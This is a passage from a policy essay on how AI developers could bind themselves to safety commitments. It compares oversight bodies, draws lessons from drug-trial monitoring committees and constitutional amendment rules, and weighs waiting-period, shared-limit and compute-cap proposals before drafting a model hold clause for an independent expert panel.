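| OpenAI's board committee | Internal safety processes | Extra safeguards or a halt to a release | Not without answering to two attorneys general, though directors can be forced out |
| Anthropic's Trust | Briefings and risk reports | A change of directors, and approval of some risk reports | Yes, if the founders and employees act together |
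| Employees | Daily work | Nothing alone, a great deal together | It can dismiss individuals, within limits |
| Outside evaluators | What the company shows them | Nothing | It can end their access |
| State attorneys general | Published frameworks and incident reports | Fines, through a court | No, but it can change the framework |
| European Commission | Documents, and models on request | Fines and limits on sales in Europe | No |
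| Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony | Orders about future conduct, if it proves a violation | No |
| Investors | Public filings, and documents in a lawsuit | Compensation | No |

OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's Trust come closest to the role of Ulysses's crew. Both can find out what is happening before a release, and both have some power to intervene. The trustees also have no financial stake in the result, which partly protects them from temptation, as wax in their ears protected the sailors.

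Neither of them has been ordered to ignore later orders. Their job is to judge what is safe or responsible at the time, so the executives can persuade them to go on. The executives' reasons may be good. But if their judgment is distorted, they will still argue for it sincerely, and they will have most of the relevant information and be addressing people who rely on them for briefings.

California's attorney general is independent of the company and harder to persuade. But under the law, the attorney general enforces the company's framework as it currently stands, and the company can rewrite it. The European Commission could restrict a model even after its developer had rewritten every rule, but it would be applying the EU's judgment of the danger, whether or not the developer had ever promised to stop.

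## What would make a commitment fit to override later judgment?

Ulysses told his crew to ignore his later orders. No AI developer has given that instruction to an outsider with the power to stop it. Such an instruction is risky because it would sometimes hold a company to a bad rule. Legislatures, courts and medical researchers have tried most of the terms a developer might use, and each term has a drawback.

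### Who declares the trigger

In all the cases from 2025 and 2026, the company itself declared the trigger. People running drug trials have a similar conflict of interest, since they have often spent years on a treatment and want it to work. Many large trials therefore show interim results only to a data monitoring committee of independent experts, who compare them with limits the researchers set beforehand. In 2002, the committee for the American Women's Health Initiative recommended ending its trial of combined hormone therapy about three years early, because the results for breast cancer had crossed the preset limit and the harms outweighed the benefits overall. The government institute sponsoring the trial stopped it.

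AI developers have begun to accept the principle. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving governments the power to block, or at least discourage, companies from deploying models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. It also proposes that governments help build up a supply of independent evaluators. Amodei would extend the blocking power to training and internal use.

But the hormone trial's committee could count cancers, whereas nobody has an equally clear measure of whether a powerful model is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects outside assessors to rely on unprincipled judgments while under heavy pressure to let development continue. A company might then continue as before with the assessors' approval. Assessors could also favor some companies for reasons unrelated to safety, so an outside trigger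 that removes the developer's bias may introduce theirs.

### Quick to tighten, slow to loosen

The two-week wait in Denver worked because cravings pass. Competition between AI developers persists, so a delay would instead help by giving outsiders time to object and the company time to see whether its reasons still looked good a few months later.

Some legislatures must approve a constitutional change twice before it can be made. International IDEA's *Constitutional amendment procedures primer* calls these requirements "double-decision rules". According to Ballotpedia, nine American states require lawmakers to approve an amendment in two successive sessions before voters consider it, and the later session can reject what the earlier one passed. In another four states, one session is enough if enough lawmakers vote in favour. Finland also allows a faster route. An amendment there normally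 waits until after the next election, but parliament can avoid the delay by declaring it urgent with five-sixths of the votes.

Scholars disagree about how much such rules matter compared with political habit. The fast route is still worth copying for an AI developer, because it lets the developer correct an obvious error quickly while a disputed change has to wait.

The delay should apply only to loosening a commitment. Many drug trials have a similar asymmetry, requiring less evidence to stop because of harm than to stop because the treatment works. But a company that can tighten a rule in a day and needs months to undo it may hesitate to tighten it at all. It could reduce this problem by letting emergency restrictions expire unless it confirms them.

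A delay by itself won't stop a company that is willing to wait, and even a supermajority requirement may not stop the people it binds if they can choose when to vote. Germany's constitution limits government borrowing, and amending it takes a two-thirds vote in both houses of parliament. After the February 2025 election, parties that might block an amendment were about to hold more than a third of the seats in the lower house. The outgoing members met in March and loosened the limit before the new members took their seats.

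A developer could prevent this by requiring the consent of someone it doesn't choose, as Ontario does when it makes signers pass an independent assessment before they can revoke. Changes to the consent rule would also have to require that person's consent, or the company could delete the rule first. The drawback is that this person may be mistaken, and the company could no longer overrule them.

### Exceptions, expiry dates and lists of changes

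Germany's borrowing limit also has an escape clause. Parliament can exceed the limit in a natural disaster or another emergency beyond the state's control, but it has to vote openly and adopt a plan to repay the debt. The government used this clause during the pandemic, then moved €60 billion of unused borrowing authority into a climate fund. In 2023 the Constitutional Court struck down the transfer, partly because the government had not adequately explained how it was connected to the emergency. The clause stayed restricted to emergencies because a court independent of the government could decide when it applied.

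Exceptions also tend to last. In March 2020, the European Union activated a clause that let governments exceed its budget limits, and kept it active until the end of 2023. Any exception to an AI developer's safety commitment should therefore have an end date.

METR wanted any developer using an exception to admit the danger publicly. That admission could alert attackers to what the model can do and help people sue the company. Leaders who dread making it may persuade themselves that the model is safe, so the duty to make it should depend on whether an outsider finds the model dangerous.

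An expiry date addresses a different worry, that a rule will outlive its usefulness. It makes leaders decide whether they still want the rule, ideally while no model is near the threshold. But it also lets opponents end the rule by doing nothing. The American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, expired in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. A developer could announce a year before the expiry date whether it will renew the rule, which would at least warn everyone who relied on it.

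The easiest safeguard to adopt is a list of every change to a commitment, noting whether each change tightens or loosens it. Zhu found that the more separate items a company listed, the fewer of its changes went unidentified. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 of its policy to 3.1, five of the 61 commitments changed materially. Its marked-up copy showed all five, but two were not clear from the company's summaries alone. Readers of a marked-up copy still have to work out which edits matter. In *Our principles*, OpenAI promises to be open about when, how and why its operating principles change, which is a weaker promise than listing the changes.

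### Three proposals from November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law under which companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified government agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which may grow longer, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). A few weeks earlier, the company had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) interprets the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of commercial pressure.

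The waiting period has an advantage over a pause commitment as a form of self-binding because it starts when training ends, whatever the company's leaders think of the danger. Someone still has to decide whether the model is more capable than earlier ones, but that is easier to measure than danger.

How much time would it buy? Lifland and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, give these estimates of how far each version would push back three milestones:

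| Waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse than the delayed one. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their similarity is not independent confirmation. Lifland also makes the generous assumption that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

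OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on shared limits and pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

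A shared limit would deal with the fear of being the only company to stop. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Perplexity may show how capable a model is, but it can't show whether the safeguards work. Leaders under pressure could easily conclude that safety methods had improved enough to loosen the limit. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of what OpenAI has published, but too harsh if the companies fill in the missing terms.

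The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies log their computing work, sort it by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In the paper's example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping that share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay the period of very rapid AI progress by about a year.

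Westover explains why the group prefers this to judging each model's safety. A developer that promises to stop near the danger may stop too late, like a driver who plans to brake near the edge of a cliff and finds that the brakes work more slowly than expected. Rivals can see a company slowing down now, but they have little reason to believe a promise to stop later. If a bad test result can halt a company's work, the company also has a reason to avoid tests that might go badly.

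A cap has weaknesses too. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't crisply define capabilities research, so a company could label doubtful work as safety research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests making companies publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that hid capabilities research in its safety work would then be funding research that helps its competitors. The same proposal concedes that much of the slowdown from a constant cap comes while models are less capable, when extra time is less valuable. Well-run risk assessment would instead slow companies most when the danger was greatest and reward them for using safer methods.

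A cap and a hold on a particular model can work together. The cap slows development without anyone having to find a danger, while the hold lets a company respond when it catches that model doing something alarming. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) argues for combining caps with waiting periods because a cap works immediately and a waiting period has more effect later. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) adds that even a waiting period needs audited computing records, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

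### A model clause

The clause below covers only holds on a single model, and its numbers are illustrative. Because a company can rewrite its own policy, the developer would sign the clause as a contract with an independent body that could enforce it in court. That body would appoint a panel of three experts for fixed terms. The panel would be funded in advance and have access to the developer's test results.

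> If the panel finds that a model has crossed the threshold, or that tests cannot rule this out, the developer stops training the model and uses it only for safety work. This hold ends when the panel finds the safeguards adequate, or after 90 days unless the panel extends it and publishes its reasons. The developer may tighten this clause at once. To loosen it, the developer needs the panel's consent and must wait 60 days after publishing a list of every change, or seven days if all three panel members agree that the clause contains a factual mistake. The developer may ask to resume early because of a rival, but it must first publish the panel's finding and admit that its safeguards fall short. If the panel agrees that resuming would reduce the overall risk, the developer may resume for 60 days at a time. The panel decides by majority within 21 days of a request, and if it does not answer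 in time, the request is refused. A repeated request needs new evidence. The clause lasts three years, and the developer announces by the end of the second year whether it will renew it. The clause does not expire during a hold.

The last part of term 5 comes from a well-known problem in trial statistics. If researchers check their results five times at the usual 5 per cent standard, their chance of finding an effect that isn't there rises to about 14 per cent. An AI developer could create a similar problem by repeating a test until the model passed. If a dangerous model had a 10 per cent chance of passing each time, and the attempts were independent, it would have a 41 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

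### The threshold was wrong

Suppose that on 1 March the panel puts a model on hold because it scored well on a test of laboratory skills. The developer's staff then discover that the answers had leaked into the training data, so the score may reflect memory instead of skill.

The leaders would have to show the panel that nobody knew about the leak when the company signed, and that the fault lies in the test, for instance because weaker models with the same data also get high scores. They would also have to supply a replacement test that the panel could run itself, because the model might be dangerous even if the old test was bad. Astra, for example, also did well on the new test that OpenAI built after it came to doubt the first.

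If all three members agreed by 22 March, the new threshold would apply from 29 March, 28 days after the hold began. Training could resume that day if the model fell below the new threshold. If only two agreed, the change would take effect on 21 May, after 81 days. That is just nine days before the original hold would end, so the slower route would mostly help the developer's later models.

Four weeks is a tight but realistic schedule. OpenAI took 25 days to go from its first finding about Astra to its final decision, including the time it spent building the new test.

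### A rival is three months ahead

Now suppose the test is sound, but the leaders believe a rival is three months ahead. The people who wrote the clause knew there would be rivals, so learning of one does not release the company from its promise. The rival's lead can still matter, which is why term 4 allows an exception but makes it hard to use.

The leaders would first have to make the public admission, then give the panel evidence that the rival had, or would soon have, a comparable model with weaker safeguards. Evidence that customers were leaving would not count. The hardest part would be showing that a second dangerous model would make the world safer. They might argue that they could use their model to find and repair software flaws before criminals exploited them.

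The panel would have 21 days to decide. If it agreed, the rival's lead would grow from about 90 days to 111, assuming the rival kept up its pace while the developer's work stood still. If it refused and the hold ran its full length, the lead would double to about six months. In practice the lead would probably grow less, because the developer could continue its other research.

Both figures depend on the leaders being right about the rival. The panel could examine a model the rival had released but couldn't see the rival's unreleased work, and it should reject a request based on rumour. This would sometimes be unfair to a developer whose fears were justified. That would be less of a problem if the rival also published audited computing records or accepted evaluators, and the request might be unnecessary if the rival had signed the same clause.

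### When the rule itself is the mistake

The strongest objection to any clause like this is that a rule hard to revoke will sometimes bind a company to a mistake. The American constitution is the usual example. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* describes amendment proposals as "dead on arrival" because they need the support of two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Good proposals fail along with bad ones. *Constitutional Handcuffs* (Albert, 2017) describes the power to amend as the key that lets citizens unlock the handcuffs a constitution puts on them, but that power is not much use if nobody can exercise it.

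Mistaken holds would not be rare. With the 90 per cent accurate test in the earlier example, 8 of every 26 models that failed would be safe. A panel could make this worse because its members would have a reason to keep extending holds. People would blame them for a catastrophe they had allowed, but few would notice the benefits lost to a needless delay.

The 90-day limit does most to contain the damage from a mistaken hold, because the panel must publicly justify any extension. It also makes the clause easier to sign, since a company that would never accept an open-ended halt may accept the risk of losing three months to an error. The fast route for correcting factual mistakes also helps, if the panel is willing to admit them. A hold affects only one model, so the developer can still sell its existing products and work on other models. If the arrangement turns out badly, it ends after three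 years.

These limits also weaken the clause. If adequate safeguards were a year away, the panel would have to extend the hold three times, each time against a company with more money at stake. And no deadline suits every emergency. If criminals were already using a rival's model to attack hospitals, people could die during a 21-day wait for permission to resume. The panel could answer in a day only if its members already knew the model well and somebody could reach them that night.
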